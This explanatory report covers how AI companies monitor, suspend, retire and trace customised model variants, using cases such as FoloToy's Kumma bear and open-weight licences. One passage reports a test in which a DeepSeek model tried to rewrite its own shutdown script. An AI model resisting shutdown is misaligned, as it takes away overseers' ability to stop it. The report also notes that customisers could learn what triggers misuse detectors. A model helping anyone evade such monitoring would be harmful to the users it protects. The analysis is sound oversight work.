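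Anthropic replied that it could not detect the most serious misuse by examining each request separately and then discarding it. OpenAI gave almost the same reason in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), even while promising customers that they could keep zero data retention. The argument shows only that someone has to store the data, since nobody can compare today's request with last week's without a record of it. Both companies then designed systems in which the customer can store it.

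Under OpenAI's *Private Safety Processing*, the customer stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated software examines related conversations together and, if it finds a possible problem, reports only the problem's type and severity to OpenAI. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the conversations, for example to appeal. In another version, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes them from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI can impose this version on a customer that previously had zero data retention, after giving written notice.

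Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the data for monitoring in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Warnings go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presented this as a retreat under pressure from business customers. That is partly right, but The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. They also have to pay their cloud provider for the storage.

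Eligible customers received zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which on Bedrock means until 31 December 2026. Until then, Anthropic accepted for these customers the monitoring gap that it had introduced the retention rule to close. It probably thought they were unlikely to misuse the models. If so, much of the protection comes from choosing who is eligible, and offering the same terms to customisers Anthropic knew little about would be riskier.

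Both schemes suit a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. They work less well if the customiser itself is misusing the model. A company that had built a variant for fraud would receive the warnings about its own fraud, and could use them to learn what triggers the detector. OpenAI would know each alert's type and severity, but its staff could not read the conversations to check whether the alert was correct, and most alerts for rare violations may be false. OpenAI would have to rely on a second automated check, other evidence about the account or what the customiser chose to disclose.

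In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that stronger privacy technology can also improve safety checks. Two such technologies are *confidential computing*, in which special hardware processes data without letting the computer's operator read it, and *remote attestation*, which lets a customer verify what software is running on someone else's machine. With both, a customer could confirm that a safety program was reading its conversations and that no employee could read them. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, so he has a stake in the approach, but he also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each time OpenAI improved its detector, for example, customers would need to check the new program before trusting it with their records.

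AI companies have held these negotiations with large businesses, and the people who use a variant rarely have any say. A tenant who tells the renting assistant about her debts may not know that OpenAI could keep her messages for 30 days, or that the association could have applied for an arrangement that stored nothing. The association can reduce the problem by telling members plainly which company runs the model and how long it keeps their messages, and by removing names and addresses the model doesn't need from requests before sending them.

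## Warning, suspending and revoking

When monitoring or an outside complaint reveals a real violation, the base-model developer must decide how much to switch off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue in *Deployment Corrections* that AI companies should prepare partial measures in advance, such as limits on particular users, features or uses. A company without them may have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and shutting it down for everyone.

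### From a warning to a closed account

For hosted variants, most of these measures already exist. They are listed here roughly from mildest to strongest:

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing, unless the customiser acts on it | The whole variant |
| Sharing restriction | Other people's use of a custom GPT | In many cases, the owner's private use |
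| Held tool update | The new definition of a tool | The approved definition, and whatever code is now on the customiser's server |
| Delisting | New users finding the variant in the directory | The customiser's server, and possibly connections made by address |
| Blocked key | Every request that uses that access key | The customiser's other keys |
| Closed account | All use of the company's models through that account | The product, if the customiser can connect it to another model |
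| Retirement of the base model | Every variant that runs on that model at that host | Variants on other models |

Delisting software may not stop people from using it. Anthropic's directory terms allow it to remove software from some or all of its directories, for reasons such as user complaints, security concerns and policy changes. But if Anthropic delisted the tenants' association's Repair Diary, a member who had the server's address could probably add it again as a Custom connector, which the directory terms do not rule out. To stop a server that steals data, Anthropic would therefore have to block its address as well.

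Blocking a key is suited to cases where the key has been stolen. The customer gets a new key, and its product is down only until someone installs it. Closing an account shuts down every product that runs on it. If the association ran both its renting assistant and an internal translation tool on one account, it would lose both if the account were closed over a violation by the assistant. This gives the base-model developer more leverage over a customiser with several products, which could lose them all in a dispute over one.

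In practice, a company may use only some of these measures. Mashable's *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it either warns or suspends a customer whose product for minors breaks its policies.

### The FoloToy case

The best-documented suspension of a customiser concerns Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and two other AI toys for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a web page.

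When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that a child should ask an adult. It also explained sexual fetishes and asked which would be the most fun to explore. Its best-known answer, a step-by-step guide to lighting a match, came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so OpenAI could not have prevented it by acting against FoloToy's account. Much of the press coverage did not distinguish between the two models.

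PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day OpenAI told the group that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies", as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*. At the same time, FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit. In an email to supporters, *Toys with AI inside* (2025), PIRG credited its report for the halt in sales. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* calls the pause voluntary and does not mention that OpenAI had suspended the company. Both accounts may be true, but FoloToy had just lost its default model, which gave it an obvious reason to stop selling.

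The halt lasted about ten days. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* quotes FoloToy's statement of 25 November that it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review". Two days later the bear was available at its old price. FoloToy's website now listed its chatbot as one from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025).

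The same week, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's web page listed two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among its choices. Neither company had answered his questions, and the article was more cautious than its headline about whether OpenAI had restored access. But OpenAI told Mashable in January 2026 that it had not reversed the suspension, and it told PIRG in March that FoloToy's access was still revoked, as Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

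So OpenAI probably never restored FoloToy's access, but the bear may still have used an OpenAI model. GPT-5.1 was still on the menu in December and, according to PIRG, in March. FoloToy's chief executive told AFP that the company had moved to something more advanced after the outcry, according to eNCA's *AI toys look for bright side after troubled start*. He did not answer Mashable's question about ChatGPT.

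PIRG considered several explanations. FoloToy might have been advertising a model it did not have, or it might have opened a new account under another name. It might have been running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but the menu would still have been wrong, because GPT-5.1 is not one of them. A cloud host or an unofficial reseller could also have supplied GPT-5.1 without OpenAI knowing who the customer was.

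OpenAI could have investigated this fairly cheaply. An employee could buy a Kumma, select GPT-5.1, say an invented phrase that nobody else would use and search the company's recent API logs for it. A match would identify the account. Without a match, OpenAI could ask Microsoft to run the same search on its cloud. Under zero data retention, either company's logs might not contain the phrase, but a filter set up beforehand would catch it as it arrived. OpenAI has not explained publicly how its model came to be on the menu.

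### How quickly OpenAI found out

OpenAI acted within a day of the report. It evidently found the right account easily once it knew the toy's name.

OpenAI took longer to learn about the toy than to act on it. In *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors its API to make sure nobody uses its services to harm minors. PIRG held its test conversations on GPT-4o before publishing its findings, and there is no sign that OpenAI did anything about FoloToy until the findings were public. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the conversations, raised a warning that nobody had yet read, or been unable to tell that the speaker was supposed to be a child. Each fault would need a different fix, and OpenAI has not said which one occurred.

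Asking customers at sign-up whether their product was for children would have helped. When PIRG applied for access to five companies' models for its March report, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, each time in less than 15 minutes. R. J. Cross of PIRG said that if she were in an AI company's position, she would at least want a list of everyone making products for children. A dishonest customiser could lie, but FoloToy was selling teddy bears openly and had little reason to. With such a list, OpenAI could have bought the toys and tested them itself.

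Outsiders who do this testing now have trouble finding out which model they are testing. OpenAI forbids customers to say publicly, without written permission, that a product uses its technology, although those on its developer platform may name a specific model. OpenAI itself was investigating in December 2025 whether another toymaker used its API at all, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). Google bars its models from products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

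PIRG still found similar faults a year later, when it tested seven AI toys in November 2026. Two of them, a stuffed panda and a rabbit, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) adds that the toys' safety filters became less reliable the longer a conversation went on. A review that sends each product a few separate questions would miss that fault.

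### Conditions for coming back

OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension and has not published what FoloToy would have to do to end it. FoloToy set its own conditions for returning to the market, carried out its own review and said after a week that it was satisfied. It reported stricter rules on content and topics, which parents and children cannot switch off.

The only outside check came from PIRG. In December, Cross again asked the bear her original questions about matches and sexual topics, and it deflected them. She called the improvement "kind of the bare minimum". FoloToy presents the result as external validation, which overstates its significance, since PIRG had published the subjects of its questions and any competent company would have fixed the bear's answers on those first. A stronger test would use new questions on the same subjects, last about an hour, and cover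 every model on offer.

A base-model developer could make passing such a test a condition of restoring access. This would give the developer a definite standard to enforce and the customiser a clear goal. If the developer thinks no test could justify restoring access, it is fairer to call the measure permanent from the start. OpenAI has used both "suspended" and "revoked" for FoloToy, and a customiser in that position cannot tell from the words alone whether to repair its product for OpenAI or find another supplier.

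### Switching to another model

When FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models, owners of its toys could already select Mistral's model instead. The company says that its toys do not rely on any single model provider.

Whether the suspension made children safer depends on what replaced GPT-4o. The replacement could have been worse, as Mistral's match instructions suggest. Kumma behaved better in December, but FoloToy had also added new rules of its own, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from the change of model. The suspension may have helped mainly by pressuring FoloToy to write those rules.

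Cutting off access to a model has one advantage over withdrawing a product from sale, because it also affects products already sold. When FoloToy stopped sales, the bears that children already owned could still talk. Losing access to GPT-4o affected those bears too, at least until FoloToy connected them to another model. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reports that Amazon has begun removing such toys and is introducing strict safety checks for those it will sell in future. Amazon can keep a toy off its site whichever model the toy uses, but it cannot switch off toys it has already sold. The two measures work best together, which requires the shop and the base-model developer to hear about the same complaint.

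### Earlier suspensions

OpenAI had faced a similar case before with Project December, a website by the game designer Jason Rohrer where people could design their own chatbots, running on GPT-3. In July 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that a man had used it to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. OpenAI then asked Rohrer to restrict what users could create and to monitor their conversations automatically, as Quach (2021) reported in The Register. Rohrer considered the conversations private and refused, and OpenAI ended his access. He moved the site to less capable models with published weights.

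Rohrer, unlike FoloToy, knew what OpenAI wanted and could decide whether to accept it. His users ended up with a weaker chatbot and none of the monitoring OpenAI had asked for, which would have done little to reassure anyone who thought the site dangerous.

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, also ran on GPT-3. In spring 2021 OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players were using it to generate sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action but did not cut Latitude off. In WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, Simonite (2021) reports that Latitude introduced a filter that also blocked innocent text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and that players were angry to learn that staff might read their private stories. OpenAI was right to insist on a quick response to such material, but Latitude had to build the filter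 in a rush, and ordinary players put up with its errors. Latitude later moved to other companies' models as well.

Dean.Bot imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and answered voters' questions shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. A political group supporting Phillips had hired the start-up Delphi to make it. OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning and the impersonation of real people without their consent. After the *Washington Post* asked the group about those rules, the group had Delphi replace ChatGPT with openly available models. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account anyway, and Delphi took the bot down, according to Dwoskin (2024) in the *Post*. The bot no longer needed OpenAI's models by then, but Delphi presumably still needed them for its other products, so suspending the whole account gave OpenAI leverage.

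OpenAI has also suspended the account of ByteDance, whose platform FoloToy later turned to. The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account* (2023) had reported that ByteDance was using text generated by OpenAI's models to train a competing model. OpenAI called ByteDance's use of its API "minimal" and suspended the account while it investigated further. Suspension is a useful intermediate measure because it stops the suspected violation before the developer has decided whether one occurred.

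Journalists or campaigners drew attention to four of these five cases, counting FoloToy, and OpenAI's own monitoring detected the other. The cases are not a reliable guide to the share of violations OpenAI finds itself, because a case that starts in a newspaper is public from its first day, while a company that closes a fraudster's account seldom announces it. They are better evidence about what happens after a violation is found. Three of the five products moved to another model, and Dean.Bot did so briefly before it closed.

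### When the base model retires

A customiser can lose its model without having done anything wrong, because fine-tuned versions shut down on the same day as the model they were made from. On 14 January 2027, every model fine-tuned from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on OpenAI's API, which will have the same effect on their users as revocation.

If the tenants' association had trained GPT-4.1 mini on its 500 letters, it could keep the letters but not the trained model, because OpenAI holds the weights. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Because self-serve fine-tuning closes on 6 January, the association would probably have to use instructions to get similar letters from GPT-6 Luna, and then repeat its tests.

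OpenAI publishes the minimum notice it gives before a retirement:

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| Specialised versions and image models | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| Preview | Can be much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

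OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 with only three months' notice instead of the usual six. Its policy allows shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI has not said that it used this exception or given any other reason. A customiser should therefore expect six months' notice but plan to be able to move in three.

The exception is sensible because, if OpenAI discovered that a model gave dangerous help which no filter could reliably block, giving six months' notice would prolong the danger. But the policy sets no minimum notice period for such a case, so a customiser whose users depend on its product should keep a second model tested and ready. OpenAI says that in some cases a customer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, though this is more likely to help a large customer, such as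 a bank, than a small one, such as a tenants' association.

Retiring a model is slow and affects every customer, but it also cuts off toymakers that could evade a suspension by using another name. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from its API fourteen months after the Kumma report, and GPT-5.1, the model FoloToy offers, on 1 April 2027.

### Unexplained removals

Without an explanation, developers can hardly tell a mistaken suspension from a justified one. In January 2024, days after the GPT Store opened, the maker of a custom GPT called Video Summarizer AI reported its removal in a post on OpenAI's forum, *My GPT with Over 5000 Chats Removed from GPT Store Without Explanation*. The GPT had been tenth in the store's education category. OpenAI's message referred only to a possible violation of its terms or usage policies. The maker read both documents, changed whatever might have been at fault and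 received a second notice that was just as vague. There was no way to appeal yet, though OpenAI's email promised one "in the near future".

OpenAI later reinstated the GPT, and the maker thanked it for acting quickly. The problem is not explained in the post. Other customisers in the thread reported similar removals, including one whose GPT had been featured in the store and another whose GPT disappeared for almost a week. Several suspected competitors of filing false reports in bulk to trigger automatic removals. They had no evidence beyond their own experience, and the thread is not enough to establish how common mistakes were. Their worry about copycats is more plausible, because users who find a GPT missing will try the next one on the list, and some won't return.

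OpenAI now has an appeal procedure for custom GPTs, although it will matter little once OpenAI retires them. The owner follows a link in the notification email or fills in a form. While the appeal is pending, the owner can't share the GPT with anyone else, and editing it cancels the appeal. OpenAI sends its answer by email but gives no deadline for it. On its help page, the paragraph headed "If the appeal is denied" repeats the text for successful appeals, so an owner who loses can't learn from it whether a second appeal is possible.

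Freezing the GPT ensures that the reviewer judges the version that caused the complaint. But an owner who thinks the decision is partly right must then choose between fixing the GPT and contesting the decision. OpenAI could avoid this by saving a copy of the disputed version for the reviewer and letting the owner work on a new one.

Anthropic's directory terms do not guarantee notice or an appeal when Anthropic removes a listing. But they require customisers to maintain a way for Anthropic and others to report security weaknesses to them, so Anthropic has a way to warn them before it acts.

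Users have also complained about Anthropic's account suspensions. The Taiwanese technology site KOCPC reports that Peter Steinberger, the founder of the agent software OpenClaw, lost access to Claude on 10 April 2026. The notice cited a violation of the usage policy and "suspicious signals", which it did not specify. Anthropic restored his account hours after his post about it spread widely, and restored another user's account after that user's story attracted attention. Both cases come from one site, and Anthropic may have been about to restore the accounts anyway. But if public attention is the fastest way to get a suspension reversed, customisers with few followers will wait longest for the same mistake to be corrected.

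### What a fair and fast procedure needs

Any legal duty aside, a useful notice would name the rule, the version of the variant and the behaviour that broke the rule, so that the customiser can understand the accusation and answer it. An example of the behaviour is especially important for custom GPTs, whose makers cannot read users' conversations. The base-model developer need not hand over a real user's messages, because a reviewer can reproduce the fault with a test request and send that instead.

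Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A fraudster who learns exactly which words trigger the detector will avoid them next time, and advance warning gives a data thief time to finish copying. In both cases, the developer can keep its detection methods secret and still tell the customiser which rule it has applied. When delay would be dangerous, it can also suspend first and explain immediately afterwards.

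When to suspend before a full review depends on how sure the developer is and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the variant really violates the rules, *h* the harm done by each day a violating variant stays up and *c* the harm done by each day an innocent one is down. Suspending during the review does less expected harm than waiting if *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

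*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

For a toy that may be discussing sex with children, *h* might reasonably be nine times *c*, so the developer should suspend it if the probability of a violation is over 10%. By that rule, the developer would suspend all 2,279 variants that one detector flagged in the monitoring example, 12.5% of them rightly, even though seven out of eight suspended customisers would be innocent. For a GPT that may be writing students' essays, *h* might be only a quarter of *c*, which would raise the threshold to 80%. The 72% probability after a second automatic check would still be too low, so the variant should stay up until a person has looked at it. The values of *h* and *c* are guesses, but writing them down in advance forces a company to decide which violations are urgent before the press asks about one.

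The formula does not include the length of the review because a longer review increases both kinds of harm by the same proportion. A faster review therefore helps both innocent customisers and endangered users, and much of the apparent conflict between speed and fairness comes from a shortage of reviewers. In the monitoring example, about 71 reviewers could clear every flagged variant in one eight-hour day, and 11 or 12 could clear those left after the second check.

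Some conflict between speed and fairness remains even with enough staff. Extra reviewers can't shorten the wait for the customiser's side, particularly if the customiser is a volunteer at a tenants' association who doesn't read the email until Saturday. Getting a second opinion from someone who did not make the first decision also takes longer. In urgent cases the developer can suspend the variant first and take both steps afterwards, with a fixed date by which it must confirm or lift the suspension. In other cases it can take both steps before suspending. User reports should move a variant up the review queue but never remove it automatically, whatever their number, because a competitor with a few dozen accounts could then get it removed.

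O'Brien, Ee and Williams base the outline of their scheme on how companies respond to computer break-ins, with preparation and monitoring before the response, and recovery and follow-up after it. Recovery was left unfinished in the FoloToy case because nobody set a test for the company's return. Follow-up would include looking for the same fault in similar products, which for OpenAI would have meant other talking toys on its API. It would also include counting errors. A base-model developer that recorded how many suspensions it reversed, after how long and for what reason could see which of its detectors was wrongly flagging customisers. It should also recheck a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed, because some customisers will have gone to another supplier instead of appealing.

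## What remains possible once the weights are distributed

After OpenAI cut off Project December, its maker moved the site to models with published weights, and no model company could cut it off again. A variant with distributed weights runs on whatever computer the customiser chooses, so the base-model developer gets no conversation logs, has no access key to block and cannot swap in a safer model.

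More customisers are choosing open-weight models. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many companies' models. The open-weight share of its traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Vercel's customers may not be typical, but a change that large is unlikely to be confined to them.

When a developer distributes a model's weights, the filters around its hosted version are not included. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to add their own filters or run the model without any.

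Some distributed variants still run on services whose operators can monitor their use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven companies that offer the model over the internet. Each can monitor its customers and close their accounts, and Meta could ask all seven to drop a harmful customer. But the model also runs on two Apple desktop computers, and a user who runs it that way has no hosting company that Meta could ask to intervene.

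Copies also outlast attempts to remove them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent, which let people download them from one another's computers. Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against a project that helped people download the weights, but this didn't remove the copies people already had. Meta has invited people to copy its Muse Spark Open model. Another company, Unsloth, has converted it for use on personal computers, and that version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, would stay online if Meta deleted its own page.

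### Licences

A licence is the one control that still applies, at least formally, after the weights are distributed. Meta's fairly strict *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires everyone who uses the weights to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes them on, changed or unchanged, must include the licence, keep a copyright notice and display "Built with Llama". If a customiser breaks the terms, Meta may end the licence, and the customiser must then delete the weights.

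Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has similar rules and some new ones. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that companies making more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a customiser can safely use them to train another model. Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer has none of these conditions. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that forbids no particular use.

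Google has dropped its restrictions on newer models. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covered the original Gemma models and their variants, and customisers could not break it or let others break it. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, customisers could add their own terms as long as these did not conflict with Google's. Google also reserved the right to restrict use remotely, which it could do on its own servers but would struggle to do on a customiser's laptop. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the latest family would use the Apache 2.0 licence instead.

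DeepSeek made a similar change earlier. The original licence for its V3 model, from December 2024, prohibited a list of uses, including military ones. Since R1, the company has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which is even shorter than Apache 2.0.

| Model family | Forbidden uses | What a customiser must pass on | How the licence can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Those in Meta's use policy, and anything illegal | The licence, a copyright notice and "Built with Llama" | Meta may end it after a breach, and the customiser must delete the weights |
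| Gemma 1 to 3 | Those in Google's use policy | The licence and an enforceable ban on the same uses | Google may end it after a breach, and the customiser must delete the weights and any variants |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | None | The licence, existing notices and a note of changed files | Patent rights end for anyone who sues over patents in the model |
| DeepSeek since R1 (MIT) | None | The copyright and licence notice | No termination clause |

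Other Chinese companies have begun adding licence conditions, mostly financial ones. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists a revenue threshold for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a security review for very large companies that want to use Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The previous GLM model had an MIT licence. Because terms can change between versions in the same family, a customiser has to check the licence of the exact version it downloads.

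Publicly known cases of enforcement are hard to find. Lambert writes that almost nobody obeys the branding rules, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. In November 2024, Reuters reported an arguably egregious one: researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military assistant on an older Llama model. Meta's policy forbids military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. But Meta had no access to revoke, and Reuters noted that it had few ways to enforce its terms.

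The duties can also get lost as developers build variants from other variants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. They found that licences tended to become more permissive from a base model to its variants, often in breach of the base model's terms. Someone who fine-tunes a variant of a variant may never see the original list of forbidden uses.

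Licences probably work best on companies that are easy to find and have something to lose. Meta can see which firms sell access to Muse Spark Open and ask the large ones for a share of the revenue. An individual fraudster is harder to find and will not be deterred by a use policy. Still, Meta can cite the policy when asking a hosting site to take down a variant made for fraud. DeepSeek has not forbidden any uses, so it could cite only the site's own rules or the law.

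### What hosting sites can do

Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and Nvidia bought it in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Gillin quotes the analyst Zeus Kerravala as saying that the site is the practical way for most businesses to get an open-weight model. A takedown there can therefore matter even when copies survive elsewhere, because many customisers won't look for them.

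*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) examines how such sites make these decisions, using incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generating models. Gorwa and Veale consider models unusually difficult to moderate. A model can contain objectionable material, as a video can, but it is also an open-ended tool, so much of the harm depends on what people later do with it. The description of a fine-tuned model tells a moderator only what its maker chose to write, so the moderator has to run the model to learn more.

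GPT-4chan was a relatively easy case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board. He used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages there, and he put the weights on Hugging Face. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere. EleutherAI had released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, so it had no use policy to enforce, and the decision was left to Hugging Face.

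When one site removes models, users can also move them to another. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, Maiberg (2025) reported in 404 Media that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hosting sites could reduce this by sharing fingerprints of the files they remove, though a fingerprint that matches only identical files would miss a copy that someone had trained for a few more minutes.

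A site can restrict access to a model instead of removing it. On Hugging Face, the owner of a gated model can require people to share their username and email address and accept the licence before downloading it, and can also make them wait for approval. This gives the base-model developer a list of people to warn if it later finds a serious fault. The owner can also withdraw someone's access, but that only prevents further downloads. People can still get the model under a false name, and anyone who has downloaded it can upload an ungated copy.

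Gorwa and Veale also describe licensing, automated content checks and policies that sites develop openly with their users, all of which they regard as important but limited. One limit is that the people affected by a variant rarely know where its weights came from. A tenant who receives a fraudulent letter can report it, but she has no reason to think of contacting Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's public data gives a base-model developer a partial view of its variants. Uploaders can name the base model they started from and say whether they fine-tuned it, merged it with another or only compressed it. Hugging Face turns these entries into a family tree, which the developer can use to find popular variants, test them and contact their makers. But the entries are voluntary, so a customiser who wants to escape a licence can leave them blank.

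Download counts do not measure how many people a variant reaches. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one company's automated system can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. The counts can also be too low, since a firm can download a variant once and offer it to a million people. They are still a reasonable basis for deciding which variants to test first.

### Tracing a variant to its base model

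If a customiser has not declared the base model, the developer may still be able to identify it. One way is to plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on 11 models and found that the answers survived later fine-tuning. However, the developer must plant the fingerprint before release, and it becomes less useful each time someone uses it in public as proof.

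Other tests need no preparation. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that uses only a model's answers. The tester gives the suspected variant and the base model the same sentence openings and counts how often both produce the same next token, then repeats the comparison between the suspected variant and a set of unrelated models. Fine-tuning usually changes a small part of a model's behaviour, so a variant should match its true base model more often than it matches the others.

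To take invented figures, a renting assistant might agree with Llama on 700 of 1,000 sentence beginnings and with the closest unrelated model on 550. Chance alone would give the difference between the two rates a standard error of about

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021.

The observed difference of 0.15 is seven times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. Because the test involves many comparisons, each one also needs stronger evidence, or one would eventually look significant by chance.

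On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs flagged by the test as related were related, and the test detected 80% to 90% of all related pairs. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, so a developer should measure the error rates again before relying on the test for the largest models.

As in monitoring, a search of a whole hosting site could produce more false alarms than real matches. If 10,000 of Hugging Face's three million models were undisclosed derivatives of Llama, a test that detected 85% of them would correctly flag 8,500. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would also wrongly flag nearly 15,000 other models. The test is better suited to checking a variant that someone already has reason to suspect.

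Someone who has the suspect's weights can compare them directly. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, using the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If two people train models separately, unit 17 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. In a variant it does, because fine-tuning leaves the units in their places. The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model *N* times and measures again. If *k* of the shuffled copies are at least as similar as the real one, the probability of such a match between independent models is at most

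*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *N*).

If none of 999 shuffles produces an equally good match, *p* is 0.001. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified every related pair. The method still worked after a model had been trained much further. A customiser could defeat this test by deliberately rearranging the units, so the researchers also built a second one that matches units by their activity. It tolerates this rearrangement and some changes to the model's structure, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms.

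In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it and said that Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later ran their tests on Miqu and also linked it to Llama 2, so the tests would have revealed its origin without Mensch's statement. Mensch did not demand that the uploader remove the model, but suggested on its page that the uploader consider giving credit.

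People can also accuse a developer of copying without enough evidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and concluded that Huawei had copied Qwen. Huawei denied it. The correlation is little evidence of copying until someone has shown how often unrelated models score as high.

A model can also resemble another without inheriting any of its weights. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the answers of its larger Muse Spark, a process known as distillation, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Comparing the answers of two such models might reveal the link, but comparing their weights probably would not. Which result matters depends on whether the licence covers training on outputs, as Meta's does for Muse Spark Open.

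Even a correct match shows the developer only where a variant came from, not who made it or what it does. Matching may be most useful after someone discovers a fault in a base model, when the developer could find undeclared variants on hosting sites and warn their makers.

### Decisions before release

Because few controls work after the weights are released, a base-model developer's strongest control is the decision to release them. It can first offer a model only as a hosted service, see how people misuse it and release the weights later. Meta does something similar. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. Lambert thinks the released model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, though the hosted Muse Spark had already reached version 1.3.

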